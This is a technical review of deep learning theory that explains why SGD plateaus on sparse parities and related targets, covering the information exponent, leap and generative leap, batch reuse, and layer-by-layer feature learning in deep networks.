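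In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) changed the optimizer and reached the lower bound, up to logarithms and factors that don't depend on $n$. In their version of sign SGD, every weight whose slope exceeds a threshold moves by the same fixed amount, and all other weights only shrink. Each neuron raises its input to the power $k$, which would make some neurons learn much faster than others if the steps weren't fixed. The threshold removes the noise on irrelevant bits. In neurons with suitable initial signs, the weights on the hidden bits stay where they started while all other weights decay.

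Their comparison of methods, without constants and logarithmic factors, shows how differently the cost can fall:

| Method | Neurons | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, as analysed by Barak and colleagues | exponential in $k$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Sparse start with $s$ inputs per neuron | $(n/s)^k$ | $s^{k-1}n^2$ | constant |
| Noisy gradient descent in an extremely wide network | exponential in $n$ | $n$ | exponential in $n$ |
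| Sign SGD | exponential in $k$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $\log n$ |

Sign SGD needs very few steps only because each step uses an enormous batch, so the plateau can still be long when measured in examples. The method also relies on knowing $k$ and on each hidden bit having its own input coordinate. Kou and colleagues warn that it could work less well on data in an unknown coordinate system.

Counting neurons can be misleading, because many of them may compute nearly the same thing. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley instead measure *effective width*, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate what all the neurons compute. A width proportional to $k$ is enough to compute the parity once the hidden bits are known. Their analysis suggests that finding those bits requires effective width times the number of examples to be about $n^{k-1}$. The analysis assumes that weights are non-negative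 and that evidence accumulates over steps as it would in one large batch. In experiments with three hidden bits among 5 to 11, the sum of effective width over all steps before success grew roughly as $n^2$, as predicted, but problems this small are a weak test.

With ten bits, wider networks fit their training data sooner, but beyond a certain width they took longer to do well on new data. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley suspect that the second layer of these very wide networks fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer.

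### When fewer examples are faster

Training on a smaller data set can take fewer steps, although these trade-offs suggest it should take more. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a parity of six bits out of 20. Gradient descent took more than 2,000 steps on all 1,048,576 possible inputs, but 1,500 on a random subset of 16,384. Each step on the subset also took much less computation, so the total fell about a hundredfold. This doesn't violate the lower bound, which sets the minimum resources training needs but not how efficiently a standard network uses them.

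This again happens because two parts multiply each other. In a two-layer network, the gradient on the first layer is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start out small. Chance imbalances in a small data set make these weights grow quickly, even though the imbalances are unrelated to the hidden bits. The larger weights then speed up learning in the first layer. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by first training on a small set with random labels, which also sped up later learning of the real task. Choosing a suitable initial scale for each layer closed the gap between small and large data sets.

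Transformers benefited from a similar change. When trained on fresh examples, they did best with query and key weights that started at eight times the default scale, which made the attention scores 64 times larger. Normalizing the queries and keys nearly removed the initial plateau on parity, but it slowed learning on modular addition and linear regression from examples in the context.

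## Information exponent, leap and staircase: when a target gives partial credit

A sparse parity gives no credit for finding only some of its hidden bits. Most targets give some partial credit, and the amount largely determines how long SGD stays on a plateau. Theorists measure this amount with the *information exponent* when the target depends on one hidden direction, and with the *leap* when it depends on several variables.

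### One hidden direction

Suppose that each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and that the label depends only on the component of $x$ along a hidden direction $\theta$:

$$y=f(z),\qquad z=\theta\cdot x .$$

A single neuron computes $f(w\cdot x)$. It already has the right function $f$, so training only has to turn its weight vector $w$ towards $\theta$. If both vectors have length 1, the alignment $m=w\cdot\theta$ measures progress. It is about $1/\sqrt d$ at a random start and 1 at the end.

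How the loss depends on $m$ becomes clear if we write $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four are

$$\mathrm{He}_1=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z,\quad \mathrm{He}_4=z^4-6z^2+3 .$$

Any two different ones are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian, just as different parities are uncorrelated on random bits. The coefficient of $f$ at degree $j$ is

$$c_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(z)\,\mathrm{He}_j(z)]}{\sqrt{j!}},$$

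and the information exponent $p$ is the lowest degree $j\ge1$ at which $c_j$ is not zero.

The cubic $z^3$ equals $\mathrm{He}_3+3\,\mathrm{He}_1$, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting $3z$ removes the first-degree part and raises the exponent to 3. ReLU and sigmoid have exponent 1, while $z^2$ and $|z|$ have exponent 2. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives a less obvious example, $z^2e^{-z^2}$, which has exponent 4 because its second-degree coefficient is zero.

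Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that the average squared error, apart from a constant for label noise, is

$$2\sum_{j\ge1} c_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

The loss is $30-18m-12m^3$ for $z^3$ and $12-12m^3$ for $z^3-3z$. With 10,000 dimensions, $m$ starts at about 0.01. The magnitude of the slope there is 18 for $z^3$ but only 0.0036 for $z^3-3z$, 5,000 times smaller.

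When $m$ is small, the lowest power dominates. In continuous time, and apart from a constant, the alignment therefore grows as

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx m^{p-1}.$$

This is the product model with $p$ parts that start at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt d$, so a neuron with only one direction to learn can have the same plateau as a circuit with several mutually dependent components.

The neuron's activation function matters too, because each power of $m$ appears only if both the target and the neuron have a coefficient at that degree. For example, if a linear neuron is trained to fit $z^2-1$, the loss does not depend on the direction of $w$, so that direction drifts randomly.

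### Why noise makes the wait longer

Ben Arous and colleagues studied online SGD, which uses one fresh example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. They rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step. The table compares their result with gradient descent that follows the exact average gradient with a step size of about $1/d$. It omits constants and, for SGD, some further logarithmic factors.

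| Information exponent | Steps without noise | Steps of online SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $d\log d$ | $d\log d$ |
| 3 | $d^{3/2}$ | $d^2$ |
| 4 | $d^2$ | $d^3$ |
| $p\geq3$ | $d^{p/2}$ | $d^{p-1}$ |

In 10,000 dimensions, exponent 4 therefore means about $10^8$ steps without noise and $10^{12}$ with it.

SGD is slower because noise limits its step size $\eta$. Over $t$ steps, the random part of the movement along $\theta$ adds up to about $\eta\sqrt t$. If this exceeds the initial alignment of $1/\sqrt d$, it can wipe out the small alignment on which the signal depends. The consistent part must meanwhile add up to the full waiting time of the noiseless equation, which is about $d^{(p-2)/2}$ for $p\ge3$. The two conditions are

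$$\eta\sqrt t\lesssim d^{-1/2},\qquad \eta\,t\gtrsim d^{(p-2)/2}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives $\sqrt t\gtrsim d^{(p-1)/2}$, so SGD needs about $d^{p-1}$ steps of size $d^{-p/2}$. The steps must be small enough that the random movements mostly cancel before they disrupt learning.

Once the alignment reaches a fixed size, such as 0.5, the rest of training takes at most about $d$ examples, whatever the exponent. For exponents of 2 or more, SGD therefore uses almost all its data to leave the starting region. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples to learn $z^2$ from random starts and 90 million to learn $z^3-3z$. When they started from an alignment of 0.5, SGD learned both quickly.

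The delay occurs even without keeping the weights at length 1, a constraint that is unusual in practice. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that ordinary SGD also needs about $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ examples for a broad class of models that includes neural networks. While the signal is weak, the weights move almost like a random walk with no preferred direction. Their length grows along with their component in the hidden direction, so the alignment stays near $1/\sqrt d$. The proof covers SGD with one example per step, and they expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples.

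Online SGD can learn from fewer examples if the loss is smoothed by averaging it over nearby weights. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) proves that about $d^{p/2}$ examples are then enough.

### Staircases and leaps

With several hidden variables, one part of the target can help with another. Let the inputs again be random bits with values $+1$ and $-1$, and consider

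$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

In a neuron with weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$, the term $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a push that doesn't depend on the other weights. The term $x_1x_2$ pushes $w_2$ in proportion to $w_1$, so $w_2$ can grow quickly once $w_1$ is large. Once $w_2$ is large too, $x_1x_2x_3$ can do the same for $w_3$. These parts are ordered, like the pair in the earlier table that reduces the loss by $u+uv$. If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the growth of each weight depends on the other two, as in the product model.

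A target has the *staircase property* if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that this condition is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a very wide two-layer network to learn the target from a number of fresh examples proportional to $d$.

In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended their earlier result to targets with missing steps. They define a target's *leap* by considering every order in which its terms can be added. Each order has a largest number of new variables added by a single term, and the leap is the smallest of these numbers across all orders.

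| Target | New variables, in the best order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1, 3 | 3 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The second target depends on more variables than the third but has the same leap, because the term $x_1$ makes the first variable easy to find. With Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new variable counts as many times as its degree in the term. For a target that depends on a single variable, the leap then equals the information exponent.

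Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about

$$d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step computes about $d$ numbers per neuron, so the total computing time is about $d^{\max(\text{leap},2)}$. The conjecture concerns fully connected networks whose initial weights favour no direction, and it assumes that the number of hidden variables stays fixed while $d$ grows.

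If the leap conjecture is right, partial credit greatly shortens training. Learning a product of six variables among $d$ inputs takes about $d^5$ steps. This falls to $d^2$ if the target also contains the product of three of those variables, and to $d$ if it contains a full staircase. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, these are ten billion, ten thousand and a hundred steps. Methods with fixed features, including networks in the lazy regime, need about $d^6$ examples for each of the three targets because they can't use what they have learned to build new features.

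### From one saddle to the next

Abbe and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs. The target had to be a sum of terms, each containing all the variables of the one before, and every leap had to be at least 2. They also changed the training procedure by training the first layer before the second and limiting the size of the first layer's weights, which could otherwise have kept growing while the second layer was frozen.

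Under these conditions, the first layer finds all the hidden variables in about $d^{\text{leap}-1}$ steps. They proved that the whole network then fits the target if every term has degree at most 1 in each variable and the activation function is suitable. They also proved that a plateau occurs when the target is a single product. If training of the first layer stops only a logarithmic factor too early, no choice of second-layer weights lets a network of limited width fit the target noticeably better than guessing.

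The network follows the saddle-to-saddle dynamics described in the first section. It finds the variables in the easiest term and fits that term, which lowers the loss. It then stays near a new saddle point until it has found the variables that the next term adds. The length of each plateau depends on how many new variables the network has to find for the next term.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with ordinary SGD, without the changes that the proof required. The target was the sum of four products, taken over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 input bits, so its leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in separate drops, after waits of roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. With a constant step size, the theorem predicts the right total time but not the shorter plateaus for smaller leaps. Proving those requires changing the step size during training and assuming that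 the leaps increase.

The leap can also underestimate training time if the target is symmetric. The target $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1, but its single-variable terms push all three weights equally. The network first learns only the sum of the variables and needs many more steps to tell them apart. Unequal coefficients usually prevent this, so the conjecture excludes a small set of exceptional coefficients.

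With Gaussian inputs, rotating the coordinates can reveal a hidden leap. The target $z_1+z_2+z_1z_2$ looks like a staircase. But if $u_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, the same target is

$$\sqrt2\,u_1+\tfrac12u_1^2-\tfrac12u_2^2 .$$

The direction $u_2$ appears only squared, so finding it takes a leap of 2. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues therefore recommend using the largest leap over all rotations.

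### The cost of a long chain

The network finds the variables in stages, so the total training time is roughly the sum of the times for each stage, and most of it comes from the largest leap. With 100 inputs and constants left out, a complete staircase of ten variables takes about 1,000 steps, while a target containing only the product of all ten would take $10^{18}$. If three neighbouring terms are missing from the staircase, the next term has to add four variables at once. That leap alone takes about a million steps, a thousand times as long as the complete staircase.

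A skill with many components can therefore be quick to learn if each component lowers the loss once the earlier ones are learned. Training plateaus for a long time when several components in a row don't lower the loss.

This reasoning has limits when the number of hidden variables is large. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target with a linear term for each hidden variable, plus a parity of many of them. Its leap is 1 because the linear terms reveal all the variables. But the network still has to compute a large parity of the variables it has found, which may itself be hard. Fitting can be slow even with few variables. On the three-variable staircase with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network soon found the variables but struggled to fit the terms, while a five-layer network fitted them better and faster.

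### Using the same examples twice

The information exponent and the leap apply when each example is used only once. Reusing examples can make training much faster, because it can extract information from the labels that a single pass misses.

For example, the label $y=z^3-3z$ has an information exponent of 3, so it has no correlation with $z$. But it exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2, which happens for about one example in 44. A learner that averaged the inputs of only those examples would get a vector that points towards $\theta$, and it would need only on the order of $d$ of them. In effect, it would replace the label with 1 if $y>2$ and 0 otherwise, and this new label has an information exponent of 1.

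SGD with squared error cannot normally do this, because the label appears in its gradient only multiplied by a function of the input. On fresh examples, the gradient therefore measures only correlations with $y$ itself. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that a second step on the same batch removes this restriction.

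Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the mechanism with a neuron that starts at zero and takes two steps on one example. If $\sigma'$ is the slope of its activation function and we keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the weights become

$$w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x+\eta\,y\,\sigma'\!\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,|x|^2\,y\big)\,x .$$

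The first step adds a small copy of the input $x$ to the weights, in proportion to its label $y$. If the second step uses the same input, that input overlaps strongly with the copy, since $|x|^2$ is about $d$. A fresh input would overlap by only about $\sqrt d$, with a random sign. Because of the strong overlap, the neuron's response depends on the label, and the second step multiplies the input by a nonlinear function of $y$ instead of by $y$ alone.

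Dandi and colleagues tested this in 5,000 dimensions with batches of 15,000 examples. For $\mathrm{He}_3$, two steps of gradient descent on the same batch produced clear alignment with the hidden direction, while training on a new batch at each step produced none. For $\mathrm{He}_4$, neither method made progress. They proved that two steps are enough to start learning a direction if some polynomial function of the label correlates with the input along it. No such polynomial exists for an even function like $\mathrm{He}_4$, because $z$ and $-z$ always have the same label.

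Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about $d^{\max(\text{leap}/2,1)}$, but no further. Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that, for many targets, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough regardless of the leap.

Their theorem covers only the first clear alignment. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can go on to learn any polynomial of one hidden direction to low error, using a number of examples and steps proportional to $d$ up to logarithmic factors. The proof applies to networks whose layers are trained separately and whose activation functions are specially chosen. However, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons behaved similarly on $\mathrm{He}_3$. Repeated training on one data set succeeded with roughly $d$ examples, while online SGD found no alignment even with about $d^2$ examples.

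The step size $\eta$ in the two-step formula must also be about $1/d$ for the label to noticeably affect the neuron's response. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that with other step sizes, training with reused batches falls back to the slower rate that the information exponent sets.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models, which often see most of their training text only once. Dandi and colleagues argue that real data sets contain many similar examples, so a single pass may have some of the same effect. This argument is heuristic, since their theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs.

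### Targets that stay hard

The *generative exponent*, which Damian and others introduced in 2024, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. Even polynomials are therefore only slightly harder to learn. Lee and colleagues' method needs more than a fixed number of steps to learn one, but still only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Some non-polynomial functions have much higher generative exponents. For an exponent of $p_*$, the method needs about $d^{\max(p_*-1,1)}$ examples.

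Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the idea to several hidden directions. At each stage, a learner may use the directions it has already found together with the label, and transform them in any way. The generative leap $k_*$ is the largest exponent that remains at any stage. They proved that about

$$d^{\max(k_*/2,\,1)}$$

examples are enough, and that no algorithm based on low-degree polynomials of the data can succeed with substantially fewer. The method that achieves this computes a large matrix from the data and extracts the hidden directions from it, so the result doesn't mean that SGD would do equally well.

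The generative leap is at most 2 for polynomials and for ReLU networks of any depth, but it is $r$ for the sign of a product of $r$ Gaussian variables, which is the Gaussian version of parity. For example, if the label is $z_1z_2z_3$ and it is very large, the three variables are probably all large, so the size of the label gives information about each of them. The sign of $z_1z_2z_3$ discards this information. It takes only two values, so any transformation just shifts and rescales it.

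The same argument applies to parities of random bits and to $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Once $x_1$ is known, that label has only two possible values, and transforming it does not help find the other three variables. Liu and colleagues sped up parity learning by repeating a small data set, but they traced the gain to faster growth of the second layer.

Damian and colleagues also proved that high generative leaps are fragile, since almost every linear transformation of the hidden variables produces a target with a generative leap of at most 2. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports a similarly favourable result for neural networks on typical targets with several hidden directions.

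These results describe how the number of examples grows with $d$, and the constant in front can still be huge. Damian and colleagues give the example

$$z_1^2+\dots+z_{r-1}^2+\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2\cdots z_r).$$

The learner can use the squares to find the space that contains the first $r-1$ directions, but not the individual directions within it. The learner needs the individual directions to use the sign, and Damian and colleagues conjecture that finding them takes a number of examples exponential in $r$.

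## How deep networks build features layer by layer and correct them backward

The leap theory concerns targets with only a few hidden directions, and a two-layer network can learn most of them. More layers matter when a network must compute intermediate features from the input before it can produce the answer. A deep network can often represent such a target compactly, but gradient descent may not find that representation, just as a two-layer network can represent any parity but may never learn it.

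Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) prove in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* that gradient descent can train a deep network to compute certain circuits of AND and OR gates, given suitable data. A two-layer network with bounded weights would need a number of neurons exponential in the cube root of the input length just to represent some of these circuits. But they also cite another of their results, that gradient descent fails to train a deep network on a task if no shallow network can do better than a trivial guess. Depth therefore seems to help training only when the first layers can make some progress without the later ones.

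### Each layer leaves a smaller problem

The first guarantees concern networks with three layers. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Nichani, Damian and Lee studied targets of the form $g(x^\top A x)$, in which a function $g$ acts on a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. They showed that a three-layer network can learn these targets from about $d^4$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Later in 2023, Wang, Nichani and Lee reduced this to about $d^2$ and extended the result to polynomials of higher degree. Nichani, Damian and Lee also constructed a function that gradient descent learns efficiently with three layers but not with two.

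Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, explain the gain as a reduction in dimension. Their simplest target first projects the input onto $d^{\varepsilon}$ hidden directions, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. It then applies a polynomial of degree $q$ to each projection, adds up the results with random weights to get a single number $h$, and outputs a function of $h$. They prove that a three-layer network, trained one layer at a time, can find

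- the hidden directions from about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ examples
- the number $h$ from about $d^{q\varepsilon}$ examples
- the final function from a number of examples that hardly depends on $d$.

With 10,000 inputs, $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and $q=3$, there are 100 hidden directions, and each of the first two steps takes about a million examples. A kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, would need about $d^2$ examples, or 100 million, to learn the quadratic part of the target and about $10^{12}$ to learn the cubic part. The three-layer network needs fewer examples because it fits its cubic polynomial in 100 variables instead of 10,000. In simulations that trained all three layers together, the dimension seemed to shrink in the same way.

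### A two-level polynomial

The lower layers of a real network rarely finish before the upper ones begin, and what they learn first may be slightly wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that training the upper layers repairs these errors. Half of their own toy example is enough to show how:

$$y=x_1^4+\alpha\,(x_1^4+x_2)^2,\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

Each unit of the network squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The lower layer starts from $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so it can represent $x_1^4$ but not the second term, which has degree 8. The upper layer could represent the second term easily if it received $x_1^4$ from the lower layer.

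When the lower layer trains alone, it fits as much of the target as it can, including the part of the second term that a degree-4 polynomial can approximate. So on some input distributions, it learns $(x_1^2+c\,x_2^2)^2$, with $c$ about equal to $\alpha$, instead of $x_1^4$. It picks up the unwanted $x_2^2$ only because no other layer fits the second term yet.

The upper layer now learns from this slightly wrong feature and produces $\alpha\big((x_1^2+c\,x_2^2)^2+x_2\big)^2$. The table shows the result at $x_1=x_2=1$, where the two terms of the target are 1 and 0.4.

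| Coefficient $c$ | Lower term (correct: 1) | Upper term (correct: 0.4) | Error in the upper term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.488 | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 1.020 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.401 | 0.0008 |

Even with the wrong feature, the upper layer accounts for most of the second term. The unexplained part shrinks from 0.4 to 0.088, so keeping the unwanted $x_2^2$ in the lower layer now reduces the error by less. Ignoring constant factors, $c$ falls from $\alpha$ to about $\alpha^2$. The better feature then improves the upper layer, which lowers $c$ again. If the lower layer had been trained by itself and then frozen, $c$ would have stayed at 0.1 and the error would have carried through to every later layer.

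With more variables, the lower layer can also fit its term exactly and still learn the wrong features. For instance,

$$\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac15(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=x_1^4+x_2^4 ,$$

but an upper layer that needs $x_1^4$ by itself can't get it from these two squares. Allen-Zhu and Li solve this with extra neurons. Three or more neurons with random coefficients usually contain enough different combinations for the next layer to recover $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$ separately.

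### The general theorem

Their theorem covers networks of this kind with $L$ levels (here and below, $L$ is a number of levels, not a loss). The target is a sum

$$\alpha_2 G_2(x)+\alpha_3G_3(x)+\dots+\alpha_LG_L(x),$$

where $G_\ell$ adds up the squaring units of level $\ell$ and has degree $2^\ell$. Each level must have far fewer units than the one below, and its weight matrices must be well conditioned. The assumption that matters most here is $\alpha_{\ell+1}\ll\alpha_\ell$, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the *information gap*. It means that lower levels contribute much more to the output than higher ones, so each level can be learned approximately while everything above it is still missing.

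Under these conditions, a variant of SGD reaches any error $\epsilon$ with time and examples polynomial in $d/\epsilon$. The features of level $j$ also improve as training moves upward. Once the first $\ell$ levels fit the target with error $\epsilon$, the squared error in the features of level $j$ is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\epsilon^2}{\alpha_j^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the next untrained level, and it disappears when no level is left to train.

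Kernel methods provably need a number of examples or steps that grows as $d$ to a power proportional to $2^L$, so no fixed polynomial in $d$ is enough as the depth grows. No similar limit has been proven for training one layer at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li only argue, from examples like the one above, that errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

The theorem is also far from ordinary deep learning in some ways. The number of levels must grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is about 3 for a billion inputs. The algorithm starts training the layers one by one as the loss falls, and keeps training the earlier ones. It also has to search for the right connections between layers.

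### Freezing the lower layers of an image classifier

To look for backward correction in practice, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They first trained only the lowest nine convolutional layers, which gave 67.3% accuracy. They then froze some or all of these nine and trained the rest of the network:

| Layers frozen | Final accuracy |
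|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| Only 1 | 79.9% |
| None (all layers trained together) | 79.3% |

Adding about 25 layers on top of nine frozen ones raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. To reach full accuracy, eight of the nine had to change again. The changes were small, with an average correlation above 0.9 between the weights of neurons trained with and without the upper layers. This fits the theory, in which the lower features are nearly right before correction.

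The experiment shows that features trained for immediate use serve later layers poorly, but it doesn't establish why. The frozen layers may have fitted signals that belonged higher up, as in the polynomial, or they may have discarded information that the upper layers needed. Freezing doesn't always hurt performance this much. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite work in which layer-by-layer training performs comparably to joint training even on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the success of some such methods to an auxiliary network attached to each layer while it trains.

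CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, seems to have an information gap. A network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point of accuracy.

### A feature has to correlate with the label

A lower layer can learn before the upper layers work only if its features already correlate with the final answer. Mossel emphasized the use of correlations between features in *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models* (2016). Malach and Shalev-Shwartz later turned the idea into a precise condition for circuits whose two-input gates form a binary tree. Their network has the same tree shape, with a small subnetwork in place of each gate. They train it one layer at a time from the bottom, with each layer trained to predict the final label directly.

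If a gate's output is positively correlated with the label, the label is 1 more often when the gate outputs 1 than when it outputs 0. Gradient descent therefore raises the subnetwork's output on input patterns where the gate outputs 1, relative to the other patterns. The subnetwork ends up copying the gate, even though the training examples don't include the gate's output. If the correlation is zero, gradient descent pushes the subnetwork's output in the same direction for all four patterns. The subnetwork becomes constant and passes no information about its inputs to the layers above.

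The theorem requires every gate that affects the answer to correlate with the label more strongly than a constant guess does, by a margin of at least $\Delta$. If the input bits are also independent, the whole circuit can be learned from a number of examples proportional to $1/\Delta^6$ times a logarithm of the input length.

Even weak correlations between input bits and the label can help a network learn parity. In one experiment, a two-layer network failed to learn the parity of five bits out of 128 when each bit was on half the time, but succeeded when each was on 60% of the time. If the bits are written as $\pm1$, each averages 0.2 in the second case, so any one of the five has a small but nonzero correlation with the label, $0.2^4=0.0016$. The correlation rises to 0.008 for the product of two of the five bits and to 0.2 for the product of four.

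### The Random Hierarchy Model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) calculated how many examples a network needs when the signal weakens with depth. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates data from the label downward, like a simple grammar. Each of $n_c$ classes can turn into any of $m$ strings of $s$ high-level features. Each of those features can turn into any of $m$ strings of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of $d=s^L$ symbols. The rules are random, but no string can come from two different features. Strings that come from the same feature are *synonyms*, and a network that recognizes them can replace each string with one symbol and repeat the process one level up.

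Deep convolutional networks learned this task from about

$$P^*\approx n_c\,m^L$$

examples. The formula follows from comparing a signal with its noise. If a particular string at the bottom is more common in one class than in another, that difference is the signal. With $v$ symbols per level, there are $mv$ possible strings, and the $m^L$ ways to apply the rules to a class spread over them unevenly, by a relative amount of about

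$$\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

In a training set of $P$ examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and contain a given string at a given place. The relative sampling noise is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The two are equal when $P=n_cm^L$. Below that size, synonyms don't look any more alike than other strings.

With three levels, strings of two symbols, and $n_c=m=v=8$, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each further level multiplies the required number by 8 but also doubles the input length, so the number grows only as the cube of that length. Two-layer networks and deep networks in the lazy regime both needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

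Cagnetta and colleagues then chose rules that made every string equally common in every class, at every level. The network's architecture still matched the data's hierarchy, but the test error stayed close to random guessing even when the training set contained over 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is the parity problem.

### When layers need no correction

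Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from about $m^L$ examples, up to smaller factors. They trained the layers one at a time. Each layer predicts the label from a single string, so it learns the probability of each class given that string. Synonyms have identical class probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, which the next layer can treat as one symbol. The lowest layer needs about $m^L$ examples, the next about $m^{L-1}$, and so on, so nearly all the data is used to train the lowest layer.

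Nothing in this procedure corrects the lower layers later, and Ren and colleagues explain why it still works. They give three conditions that together make layer-by-layer training sufficient:

1. The lower-level parts of the target correlate with the output.
2. The signal from the output is clean, so a lower layer doesn't fit anything that belongs to a higher level.
3. A layer that fits this signal also learns features that the next layer can use.

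In the Random Hierarchy Model, the second condition holds because, once the feature behind a string is known, the choice of synonym gives no further information about the label. Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomials violate this condition, so the unwanted $x_2^2$ appeared and the lower layer needed correction. Both theories require the first condition. Ren and colleagues don't claim that their conditions are necessary for learning in general, and their network is given the length of the strings in advance.

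### Where the assumptions fail

Correlations with the final output can fade with depth or be absent altogether. A tree with five levels of three-input gates and 243 independent random input bits illustrates the difference. If each gate outputs the majority of its inputs, its correlation with any one of them is ½. Each input bit then has a correlation of $1/2^5=1/32$ with the final output, which starts to stand out from sampling noise after about a thousand examples. If each gate computes a parity instead, every input bit and every gate below the top has exactly zero correlation with the final output.

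Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, measure the same difference by flipping input bits at random. Flipping 5% of the bits leaves the majority tree's output with a correlation of about 0.55 to its original value, but reduces the parity tree's correlation to less than one in a hundred billion. They prove that this correlation falls exponentially with depth for trees of nonlinear gates on independent inputs, and doubly exponentially if each gate's output is uncorrelated with any single one of its inputs.

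For fully connected networks trained by noisy gradient descent, the loss of stability gives a lower bound on the training effort. With partly correlated gates, the bound grows only polynomially with the input length, because even a tree with many inputs needs few levels. With uncorrelated gates, it grows faster than any polynomial. These bounds don't apply to the Random Hierarchy Model, because the label generates all of its inputs, so they are not independent.

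Mutually dependent components resemble the parity tree. In Reddy's labelling task, for example, the record of the previous token is a lower-level feature that doesn't correlate with the answer. The first condition therefore fails, and so does the information-gap condition, because the lower level contributes nothing by itself. Backward correction doesn't help, because it refines features that are already roughly right and needs an upper layer that already partly uses them.

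Joint training can still succeed because a partly formed upper layer passes some gradient down, as in Barak and colleagues' parity experiment with squaring neurons. The layers then depend on each other's slow early growth, as in the product model, and the guarantees for layer-by-layer training don't apply.

Natural data probably lies in between. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a small network on single 3-by-3-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. The correct class was among its five best guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, so even tiny patches of an image carry some information about its label.

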